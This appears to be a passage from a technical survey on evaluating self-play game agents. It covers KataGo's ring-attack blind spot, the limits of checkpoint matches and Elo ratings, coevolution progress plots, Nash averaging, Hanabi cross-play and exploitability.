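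The third game was quieter. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report, says that Shin started with an 18.5-point advantage and an estimated 99% chance of winning. The middle game had no fierce fighting, the two sides mostly competed for territory, and Shin won by 11.5 points. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), a South Korean newspaper article, likewise attributes the win to taking territory and avoiding fights.

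The margins support this account. Even in the games it lost, KataGo made up part of its initial deficit, about 12 points in the second game and 7 in the third. Part of that gain may reflect Shin's willingness to give up points for safety. In a successful ring attack, by contrast, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until it suddenly loses a large part of the board, often in a game that ends with a difference of more than 100 points. None of the reports describes such a collapse. Shin's victory therefore shows that two stones and a large time advantage were enough for the best human player to win the match, but not whether KataGo can now judge a ring correctly.

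## Why matches against earlier checkpoints miss shared errors

The ring error stayed in KataGo's networks for years while the program kept getting stronger. Developers of self-play programs commonly track progress by playing newer checkpoints against older ones, because these matches need no oracle or outside opponent. But if results are non-transitive, a program can beat one predecessor after another without improving overall. And if all versions share an error that none of them exploits, developers cannot detect it from the results.

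### Promotion matches and Elo ratings

AlphaGo Zero's training produced a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each new checkpoint played 400 games against the best network so far, with 1,600 search simulations per move, and replaced that network if it won more than 55% of the games. The 55% threshold makes it unlikely that a checkpoint is promoted by luck. Over 400 games between equally strong players, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a checkpoint only as strong as the current network would be promoted about 2% of the time.

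Developers often convert match results into Elo ratings, using the formula given earlier for the score a player should expect at a given rating gap. In the version that *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses, each game changes a player's rating by 32 · (S − E), where E is that expected score and S is the actual one, with a draw counting as half a win. A win between equally rated players is worth 16 points. Solving the formula for the rating gap that corresponds to a score of p gives

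D = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A score of 55% is therefore worth about 35 points.

Projects differ in how many earlier checkpoints they use in these matches. The Go program QZero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), keeps a pool of past networks and updates their win rates against the latest one, which takes less computation than calculating Elo ratings. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), each saved checkpoint plays 4,096 games, divided evenly among all earlier checkpoints. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports 2,000 games between every pair of 22 checkpoints, or 462,000 games in all, for Ataraxos, which plays the hidden-information board game Stratego.

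### A gain of 105 points without any improvement

Suppose Versions 2, 3 and 4 each score 55% against the version before. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, so a developer who matches each version only with its predecessor adds up the three leads and reports a gain of 105 points. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts that Version 4 will score 65% against Version 1. But if Version 4 plays exactly like Version 1, it will score 50%, and the real gain is zero.

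The table shows each version's score against the others, its rating from the chain of matches, and the rating that best fits all six pairings.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Chained rating | Rating from all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 45% | 55% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 55% | – | 45% | 55% | 35 | 9 |
| Version 3 | 45% | 55% | – | 45% | 70 | −9 |
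| Version 4 | 50% | 45% | 55% | – | 105 | 0 |

Playing every pairing removes the false gain, but the ratings are still misleading. Version 2 ends up 18 points above Version 3 even though it loses to it, because the pool contains two copies of the player that Version 2 beats. With ten copies, the gap would grow to about 52 points. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes this distortion by "clones", which don't have to be identical as long as they perform similarly. Checkpoints saved close together in one run are likely to be clones, so a checkpoint that does well against the run's most common style can get too high a rating.

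*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that changing which board-game programs were evaluated could significantly shift the ratings of programs that had not changed. The paper therefore treats its Elo scores only as supplementary information.

Elo ratings can also fail when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves this for some very simple transitive games. Elo fails there because rating gaps have to add up. If two successive versions each score 55% against the one before, Elo predicts that the last will score 60% against the first. In an actual game it might score 52% or 90%, and then no three ratings reproduce all three results.

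### An error that every version shares

A full table of pairings can reveal a cycle among the versions in it. It can't reveal an error that none of them exploits. The expected score of version i against version j is

score(i, j) = Σ_g P_ij(g) · z(g)

where g runs over all possible games, P_ij(g) is the probability that these two versions play game g, and z(g) is version i's score in it. If no version ever steers into some region of the game, every game that passes through the region has probability zero and drops out of the sum. The score is then the same whether the versions judge the region perfectly or get everything in it wrong, as long as their judgement doesn't change the moves they play outside it. Positions missing from the training data drop out of the value loss in the same way.

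In the toy game described earlier, every version enters the risky line when it plays as A, and a full refutation by B occurs once in a million risky games. When two versions play a match and swap sides, each wins nearly all its games as A, so the score is 50%. A tournament as large as the one for Ataraxos would have a 37% chance of containing at least one refutation, and a single refutation would change one pairing's score by 0.05 percentage points. Playing more games would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

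Promotion matches may cover fewer positions than training. AlphaGo Zero sampled its early moves in self-play, but in promotion matches it always played the move with the most visits. If B's exact moves receive 1% of the visits, B never plays them in a promotion match.

A version that has corrected the error can even lose a match to an older version that still makes it. Suppose a new version of the toy program rates the risky line correctly and takes the draw as A, but has not learned the refutation for when it plays as B. Against an older version, it draws half its games and loses nearly all the others, for a score of about 25%. That is equivalent to a loss of 191 points, and a promotion test would reject the new version. If it also learns the refutation, it scores 75% and gains 191 points, because it can now exploit the older version's mistake.

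In an extreme case, Zhou and Riis's seven-heap Nim programs kept gaining rating points against their own earlier versions without learning to tell which player was winning.

### Tables of players against their ancestors

Researchers in artificial coevolution ran into these problems in the 1990s. They evolved two populations, such as simulated pursuers and evaders, against each other and let the individuals that did best against current opponents reproduce. A pursuer's catch rate is a poor measure of progress here because it can stay flat whether both sides improve or neither does.

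In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed the CIAO plot ("Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent") to distinguish steady progress from cycling. After a run, the best individual of each generation in one population plays the best opponent of its own generation and of every earlier one, and a shaded table shows the results. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradient, with the largest wins against the oldest opponents. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands, because an individual beats its recent opponents but loses to some older ones.

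Real tables rarely look like that. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) examined 22 published examples and found none with regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and the other ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles, which the paper calls tartan. Some researchers had taken this pattern as evidence of cycling.

To find out what the tartan pattern means, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players for rock–paper–scissors, where cycles are built into the rules. In their simplest experiment, each player had three probabilities, one per move, and mutation changed them gradually. Two populations of 20 players went through a full cycle about every 40 generations, and blurring out the small details of the table revealed clear diagonal bands. The tartan pattern appears when play changes in jumps. If both populations play rock until one switches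 to paper at generation 55 and the other to scissors at generation 60, the table contains a uniform rectangle with abrupt edges. Irregular cycling and random drift between strategies both produce many such rectangles, so they are hard to distinguish without also recording which moves the players make.

Nolfi and Floreano extended the table to a "master tournament" in which every generation also meets opponents from later ones. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, used a smaller version for creatures that compete for a cube. They sampled about every tenth of 500 generations, which reduced the number of matches by a factor of 100. Lost abilities are easy to see in these tables, because one generation's champion defeats an opponent and the next champion in the same population loses to it. The ability often returns a few generations later, but it can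 also disappear for good.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026), for example, trains a program by self-play in a simulated game of badminton. Ding selected 30 saved checkpoints, one every 0.2 million training steps up to 6 million, and used them as fixed opponents, with 200 rallies for each pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but the table also has groups of neighbouring results that don't fit this order. Each result near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Some 20 of the 435 pairs would fall outside that margin by chance, so an isolated exception means little, but a group of neighbouring exceptions is harder to attribute to chance.

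Ding also had the 6-million-step checkpoint play the 3-million-step checkpoint under slightly different physics, without retraining either. Each result covers 1,000 rallies, and the last column gives the equivalent Elo gap.

| Conditions | Win rate of the later checkpoint | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 86.5% | 323 |
| Air drag 20% lower | 54.0% | 28 |
| Air drag 20% higher | 78.1% | 221 |
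| Players 15% slower | 69.8% | 146 |
| Players 15% faster | 86.8% | 327 |
| Reaction time 0.05 seconds longer | 60.3% | 73 |
| No misses on very fast shots | 96.3% | 566 |

The later checkpoint remains ahead in every row, so it did not simply memorise a trick for one set of conditions. But most of its advantage disappears when there is less drag on the shuttle. Unlike a new opponent, a change in physics alters the game itself, but both put the program in situations that were not in its training games. The 323 points measured in the original game don't apply in those situations.

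### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, traces much of the confusion about coevolution to the word "progress". One player is better than another only with respect to a set of opponents and a rule for combining the results, such as the average score. Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress by the opponents they refer to:

- Local progress means that new players do better than their ancestors against current opponents.
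- Historical progress means that they do better against all the opponents the process has encountered so far.
- Global progress means that they do better against all possible opponents.

Selection directly rewards local progress. Researchers can extend this to historical progress by making new players face an archive of old opponents. No comparable method exists for global progress, because it would require opponents that nobody has found yet. AlphaGo Zero's promotion match tests a new network against a single current opponent, and even a full table of results between checkpoints covers only the history of one run.

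Historical progress can conflict with global progress. Suppose a run has met ten of 1,000 possible opponents. One player beats eight of the ten and 300 of the 1,000, and another beats six of the ten and 700 of the 1,000. The first player looks better in a historical comparison but is much worse overall. Something like this happened in an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that Miconi cites. Robots that had evolved against an archive of past champions were better at beating their own ancestors than robots that had evolved without one, yet in some conditions they lost when the two groups met. As the archive grew, each new champion made up a smaller share of it, so the robots faced new opponents less and less often.

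Some definitions of "better" avoid part of this problem. According to Miconi, Sevan Ficici showed that if a process looks for a Nash equilibrium and never discards an opponent, it never needs to reinstate a champion that it has replaced. A process that looks for the highest average score may have to reinstate one. The guarantee requires comparing candidates against every opponent encountered so far, and the champion may be a mixture of several strategies. Even with the guarantee, the current champion may not be the best player found so far.

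Pagliuca and Nolfi (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four training methods by both historical and global progress. Their simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network, played predator and prey in an arena of 3 by 3 metres. The methods differed in how they chose opponents:

- Archive saves the best robot of every generation and draws opponents from this collection at random.
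- Maxsolve* also keeps an archive, but limits it to 25,000 robots and removes those that do no better than another robot against opponents from any period.
- Archive* has ten separate populations contribute to one archive, so the opponents are more varied.
- Generalist has no archive. It trains copies of ten robots against ten opponents, then tests them against all 80 opponents in the current population. A copy replaces an existing robot only if it does better in this wider test.

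The Generalist test is meant to filter out improvements that are only local. A change that helps against the ten training opponents but hurts against the other 70 is unlikely to survive.

Pagliuca and Nolfi ran each method ten times, with 75 billion simulation steps per run. To measure historical progress, they had robots from 11 points in a run play opponents from all 11. All four methods improved over the long term, but only Generalist improved in every phase. With Archive and Maxsolve*, the final robots did steadily better against older opponents only over the last four phases. Before that, older opponents were not consistently easier.

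The estimate of global progress uses one champion predator and one champion prey from each of the 40 runs, and every predator plays every prey. A predator scores more for a quicker capture, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

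Generalist was significantly better than each of the others in both roles, while the difference between Archive and Maxsolve* could be chance. Archive came last, though it had trained its robots against their own history more directly than Generalist had. But Generalist didn't eliminate exploitable errors. One of its predators was generally effective but started spinning harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

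In Go, too, past opponents did not cover all the possible ones. A KataGo network that had learned to beat every earlier ring attacker still lost many games to a new one.

### Do cycles disappear at high skill?

Checkpoint matches would be more trustworthy if strong players rarely formed cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that this is true of games people enjoy playing. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with stronger strategies higher up. The wide middle contains many strategies that beat one another in cycles. Towards the top there are fewer ways to play well, so results depend mostly on skill rather than style.

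Czarnecki and colleagues first prove that the middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide. In Go, players can exchange at least 1,000 bits of information through where they place their stones, while either player can still win. This is enough to construct 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies that each begin by encoding their own number in their moves and reading the opponent's. Each pair then looks up in a prearranged table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any set of results, including a cycle that runs through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, and the paper places them in the middle of the top.

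In a simplified model, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. A training process that always finds a strategy that beats its whole population will keep reaching higher layers, provided the population is at least as large as the layer it must get past. As the layers become smaller, fewer opponents are needed. If this describes real games, a strong program that beats a modest number of its predecessors has probably made real progress.

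Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in games including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. They generated about 1,000 players per game, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead and which random numbers it used. In the games people play, cycles were most common among players of middling strength and rarer among weaker and stronger ones. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in human games from the website Lichess, with the most cycles near the most common ratings and fewer among the highest-rated players.

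The layered model fits the results in 19×19 Go poorly. KataGo beats professionals but loses to the ring adversary, which loses to amateurs. In the model, a player can't be in a lower layer than anyone it beats. Because these results form a cycle, KataGo, the adversary and the amateurs must all be in the same layer. So either the layer near the top of Go is wide enough to hold both amateurs and superhuman programs, or KataGo is much further from the top than its results against people suggest.

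The second possibility would leave the hypothesis intact, since the hypothesis mainly concerns strategies close to perfect play. But the hypothesis would be less useful for judging a program, because a high rating would no longer indicate that the program had reached the narrow part.

The experiments could hardly have revealed such a case. None of the sampled players had trained to exploit a particular opponent. A 3×3 board has room for a ring of eight stones around the centre but no room for enemy stones outside it, so the encircled-group error can't arise there. The chess data come from people, who learn from a wide range of opponents and can recognise a trick after losing to it once or twice.

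Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that cycles may affect algorithms disproportionately. A training process designed to beat certain opponents can find a strategy that beats them but is otherwise weak. They cite the exploits people found in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and the specialised exploiters in the training of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program. Their claim about what strong strategies look like is therefore compatible with the Go results if self-play can produce programs that win nearly all their games but still have major weaknesses.

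### What checkpoint matches can establish

Matches against old versions are good at detecting forgetting. If a new checkpoint loses to an opponent that its predecessor beat easily, training has damaged something, and a few hundred games are enough to notice a large drop. But distinguishing a gain of 10 Elo points from no gain at two standard errors takes nearly 5,000 games, compared with 400 for a gain of 35.

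A flat rating curve doesn't necessarily mean that learning has ended. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, strategies kept changing after the ratings levelled off, and some later checkpoints beat earlier opponents in the other role. The ratings were flat because later players weren't consistently stronger.

Direct matches can also show whether a change to the training helped, even when results against a common ancestor may not. *The Predictive--Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) compares a modified training method with the ordinary one in ten matched pairs of runs on GuanDan, a Chinese card game. In direct matches between the two kinds of player, results fluctuated around zero and neither kept a reliable advantage. Both kinds had improved against the network they started from, so the modification would have looked successful by that measure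 alone.

Later Ataraxos checkpoints generally beat earlier ones across the whole table of 22 versions. This is good evidence against large cycles or widespread forgetting among those versions, but the results are not evidence about strategies that none of them tried.

Matches against old checkpoints can also prove that a program is exploitable. A best response does at least as well as any particular opponent, so if an old version scores 60% against the newest one, the best response scores at least 60%. But low scores by old versions don't prove that the best response would also score low. If every older KataGo network scored only 10% against the newest, a best response would score at least 10%, and it could still score the 97.3% that the adversary achieved.

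## Comparing agents from separate training runs

Checkpoints from one run can share errors because they have the same training history. Developers can get more varied opponents by training again with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the random choices during play. They can also change the training recipe or add a pool of fixed opponents.

The benefit of additional runs depends on the cause of the error. Suppose each run of the toy program has a 10% chance of learning to refute the risky line. With ten runs, there is about a 65% chance that at least one learns it, and that run will expose the error in the others as soon as it plays them. If the chance is 0.1% per run, the chance that at least one of ten learns it is only about 1%. A run is less likely to learn to correct errors that come from the network design or from positions that are rare in every program's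 self-play. For example, three separately trained AlphaZero networks misjudged the same 4×4 tic-tac-toe positions, and Go programs from different teams shared the ring error.

### Five recipes for Exploding Kittens

The choice of opponents can reverse a ranking of agents. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for two-player Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Each player starts with eight cards, and the other 35 form a face-down pile that contains one Exploding Kitten. A player who draws it without holding a Defuse card loses. Other cards let players skip a draw, look at the next cards in the pile, pass turns to the opponent or cancel the opponent's move.

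Training had two stages. A new network first learned to copy several teachers, then played 1.25 million games in a league. The league began with a set of fixed opponents and gained a frozen copy of the learner every 10,000 games, so copies gradually came to dominate it. Ananda Kumar compared five recipes:

- A copied five agents trained with different learning algorithms and one rule-based bot. Its league had 30 fixed opponents.
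- A-plus differed from A in one setting, which reserved 40% of league games for the fixed opponents and left the rest open to the whole pool.
- B-grpo copied six checkpoints trained with a single algorithm, GRPO, and its 26 fixed opponents also came from GRPO.
- B-ppo did the same with another algorithm, PPO.
- D started from random weights without any teachers, and its only fixed opponent was a player that made random moves.

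The best ten checkpoints of each recipe played a round robin, and the top 20 of those 50 advanced to a playoff with 2,000 games per pair. Playoff rank depends on how many of the other 19 agents an agent beat. The 20 also played four outside opponents: the random player, the rule-based bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same information as the agents, presented as text.

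| Recipe | Agents in playoff | Win rate against language models | Against random player | Against rule-based bot | Average playoff place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 3 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | 9 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| D | 2 | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
| B-ppo | 1 | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| A | 5 | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

A-plus did best against all four outside opponents, yet its three agents came 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays copies of itself learns to beat strong players similar to itself, while one that keeps meeting fixed opponents learns to handle unfamiliar play. The training logs fit this explanation. Near the end of training, the A-plus runs played 58% to 60% of their games against fixed opponents, compared with about 30% for B-grpo and 3% for D. But nobody has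 tested the explanation, for instance by trying several values of the reserved share. There is also no such log for recipe A, the closest comparison.

The 7.5-percentage-point gap between A and A-plus against the language models is about seven standard errors, so luck in the test games can't explain it, but luck in training might explain it because every run used the same random seed.

A-plus had also already faced two of the outside opponents in its training league, the random player and the rule-based bot. Only the language models were new to it, and they were weak. Qwen3-30B won exactly half its games against the random player, and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. Many of A-plus's fixed opponents were weak too, so it may have had more practice at punishing poor play. The results show that A-plus beats weak, unfamiliar opponents more reliably, but not that it would be harder for a strong opponent to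 exploit.

The low playoff places also need some caution because all 20 agents are checkpoints from five training runs, and nine of them come from the same B-grpo run. The best-placed A-plus agent won six matches and lost 13. If nine of those losses were to the B-grpo checkpoints, it beat six of the other ten agents. The playoff's winner, a B-grpo checkpoint, also did well against the language models, winning 92.2% of its games, which is statistically level with A-plus.

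### Training opponents in Big 2

A study of another card game seems at first to point the other way. In Big 2, four players with 13 cards each compete to get rid of their cards first. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for 320,000 games against one of three kinds of opponent: the current version of the agent, a mixture that included its saved checkpoints, or a hand-written bot called Smart. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three bots. An agent as good as the bots would win 25%. The results for agents trained with PPO were:

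| Opponents in training | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the current version worked best even when the test opponent was Smart, which the third agent had trained against. Patwa's explanation is that games against a deterministic bot keep reaching the same narrow range of positions, while old checkpoints make mistakes that the agent can already exploit. With a second learning algorithm, training against the current version again came first on all three tests, but training against checkpoints did worse than training against Smart.

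The advantage over checkpoints is less certain than it appears in the table. With PPO, none of the three differences reaches two standard errors, and each result comes from a single training run. Self-play also produced more training data per game. The agent learned from all four seats when it played itself but from only one when it played Smart, and it did not learn from seats played by old checkpoints. Because the number of games was held equal, part of the benefit of self-play may come from the extra data rather than from better opponents.

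The two studies don't really conflict. A-plus trained against a mix of 30 fixed opponents and copies of itself, whereas the Smart-only agent faced one bot throughout a short run. Patwa also measured success only against simple bots, and lists matches between independently trained agents as future work. Such matches reversed the agents' ranking in Alpha-Kitten.

### Counting duplicates once

Even with a full table of results, the ranking depends on the scoring method. In the Alpha-Kitten playoff, one recipe A agent came second by games won but ninth by opponents beaten. It won eight matches with an average score of 64.6% and narrowly lost 11 with an average score of 46.1%.

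Ananda Kumar also reports that 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents in the earlier round robin formed a cycle. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because 25% of trios would form a cycle if every match were a coin flip. The lower-rated agent clearly won in 26 of the 190 pairs, which is better evidence because chance would produce at most about five such results.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) cites a clearer cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat an older program, Zen, in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to a larger set of programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

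Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which prevents copies of an agent from influencing the ranking. It first converts each win rate P into log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 1.39. Next comes an imaginary game in which two players each choose a mixture of agents, and the payoff is the average log-odds of the first player's agent beating the second's. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture p* that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average log-odds against that mixture:

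n_i = Σ_j p*_j · ln(P_ij / (1 − P_ij))

Take three invented agents that form a cycle, and then add eight identical copies of C:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Elo with one C | Elo with nine Cs | Nash average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 40% | +47 | −38 | 0 |
| B | 20% | – | 60% | −47 | +38 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding copies of one agent to a pool can reverse the Elo order even if no agent's play changes. Suppose A scores 80% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. In a pool with one copy of each, A averages 60%, C 50% and B 40%. With nine copies of C, each agent has ten opponents. A's average falls to (0.8 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 44%, B's rises to (0.2 + 9 × 0.6) / 10 = 56%, and each copy of C stays at 50%.

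The equilibrium mixture with one C is 18.45% A, 18.45% B and 63.1% C. A's Nash average is then 0.1845 × 1.386 − 0.631 × 0.4055, which is zero apart from rounding, and the same calculation gives zero for B and C. With nine Cs, the mixture splits the 63.1% equally among them, about 7% each, so the Nash averages stay at zero. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example, where each of three agents beats the next 99% of the time, adding one copy of an agent breaks the three-way tie under plain averaging.

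Nash averaging can leave most match results out of the ratings, as it would in the Alpha-Kitten playoff. The winner beat all 19 other agents, so the equilibrium mixture would consist of the winner alone. The nine B-grpo checkpoints would no longer distort the ranking, but every agent's Nash average would depend entirely on its match against the winner. Adding the four outside opponents would change nothing, because the winner beats them too, so A-plus's better results against them would not count. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* similarly criticizes Nash averaging over tasks because it may base ratings on only a few tasks and doesn't let users give the important ones more weight.

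Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on which agents are in the table, and that the mixture can change abruptly. In one of their examples, a tiny change in the results raises one agent's share of the mixture from half to all of it. The method has an advantage over averaging for finding blind spots, provided someone has already found an opponent like KataGo's ring adversary. Adding copies of ordinary opponents to the table would not reduce that opponent's influence, whereas it would dilute its results in an average.

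### Cross-play in cooperative games

In a two-player zero-sum game, perfect players from separate runs would achieve the game's true value against each other. If they don't, at least one has made a mistake. In a cooperative game, players from two perfect teams may be unable to work together because their teams have settled on different conventions.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show how agents from separate runs can fail to coordinate. Two players each pick a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time with a copy of themselves. Agents from separate runs pick the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better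 with the 0.9 lever, the only one that differs from the rest, but ordinary self-play favors the levers that score 1. A value function trained this way is accurate when the partner is a copy, but it greatly overestimates the score with a partner from another run.

To detect the problem, researchers pair agents from separate runs, which they call cross-play. For a game with two roles, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two runs as

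XP(1, 2) = ½ · [J(1 in the first role, 2 in the second) + J(2 in the first role, 1 in the second)]

where J is the team's expected score. The gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores shows how much the agents rely on conventions that only their own copies know.

The standard test is Hanabi, a card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues found that agents from a strong self-play method scored 24.09 with copies of themselves but 17.65 with agents from other training runs. Their remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels interchangeable features of the game, such as the card colours, for each partner during training, so the agents can't build conventions on those labels. It raised the score across runs to 22.07. The drop was larger with three players. *Off-Belief Learning*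 (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 across runs.

Later methods have almost closed this gap, but their agents can still fail with other partners. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested two-player Hanabi agents with their own copies, with agents from other runs of the same method, with bots trained on records of human games, and with a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular among human players:

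| Method | Own copy | Other runs | Human-trained bots | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO with a large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code written by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| PPO guided by code from GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

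The entropy bonus in the second row rewards an agent for spreading its probability over several moves. It removed almost all of the gap between runs, but these agents did no better with the human-trained bots than ordinary PPO agents did, and they scored under 5 with the convention bot. A developer who tested them only with partners from other random seeds would have concluded that the problem was solved.

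Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that, in an idealised form of the training, any sufficiently large entropy bonus makes every run converge to the same policy, whatever its starting weights. Cross-play scores then equal self-play scores, but only because the second agent is effectively a copy of the first. In the limit of an infinite bonus, every agent would play completely at random, so there would be no cross-play gap even though the agents would be useless. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the training could have produced different agents.

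Changing the code may not provide that variety either. Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents for the cooperative card game Yokai with 22 versions of the same algorithm, varying details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of layers. They kept the 11 versions that played well enough with their own copies. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. They take this as support for testing with random seeds alone, which takes far fewer resources. The result also suggests that a team can rewrite many details of its program and still get agents with the same habits. But Wolski and colleagues tested only one game and one method.

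In the last two rows of the table, the partners share more knowledge. Chirra and colleagues had language models write Hanabi-playing programs, improve them through self-play and, in the last row, guide the training of a neural network. Both approaches used a written description of the bot's conventions, so their high scores with that bot don't measure how well they play with a complete stranger. Without the description, Claude Fable 5.1's programs still scored 14.87 with the bot, far more than the first three methods. In other cooperative games, programs by models from different companies also worked well together. Chirra and colleagues note that knowledge from pretraining may help them do so, which means agreement between two companies' models is not fully independent evidence.

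### A language model with a fixed question-setter

Language models can also do well in their own training game while getting worse outside it. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one model in two roles. The proposer receives an answer and uses a search engine to write a difficult question that leads to it. To filter out faulty questions, the system gives the solver the documents the proposer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones, and discards the question if the solver can't answer it. The solver then has to answer the remaining questions by searching. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns more when the solver fails.

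Lu and colleagues compared this with training only one of the roles while the other stayed fixed. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the scores are averages over seven outside question-answering tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5 |
| Solver only | 44.2 |
| Proposer only | 41.7 |
| Both roles | 49.5 |

With a fixed proposer, the solver's success rate in the game quickly levelled off near 90%. Its scores on two of the outside tests, NQ and 2Wiki, rose at first and then fell. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since the solver had mastered the kind of question this proposer generated and nothing pushed it to improve further. The average over all seven tests still ended above the starting score.

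When both roles learned, the solver's success rate in the game eventually dipped because the proposer was writing harder questions, but the solver's scores on the same two outside tests did not drop. A developer who looked only at the success rate in the game would have preferred the solver with the fixed proposer.

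## Training an opponent to find the worst case

Fixed opponents, such as checkpoints, agents from other runs and hand-written bots, reveal only the weaknesses they happen to exploit. Testing against them can even reward brittle agents, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because an agent can score well by exploiting their particular mistakes while remaining vulnerable itself. A more direct test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it.

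### Best response and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, let σ₁ be the agent's strategy when it moves first and σ₂ its strategy when it moves second. The exploitability of σ₁ is

max_τ u₂(σ₁, τ) − v₂

where τ runs over all strategies for the second player, u₂ is the second player's average result, and v₂ is the second player's average result when both sides play perfectly. The formula for σ₂ has the roles reversed. Since v₁ and v₂ add up to zero, they cancel in the average over both seats, and the exploitability of the whole agent is

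e(σ) = ½ · [max_τ u₁(τ, σ₂) + max_τ u₂(σ₁, τ)]

Some papers leave out the ½ and report the sum, called NashConv, so their numbers are twice as large.

An agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses on average to an opponent that always plays paper. Paper wins 50% of games against it and loses 25%, for an average of +0.25, while rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0.25. Matches against a copy of itself, or against a perfect opponent that plays each move a third of the time, wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the agent breaks even in both. The best response is itself easy to beat, since it loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors.

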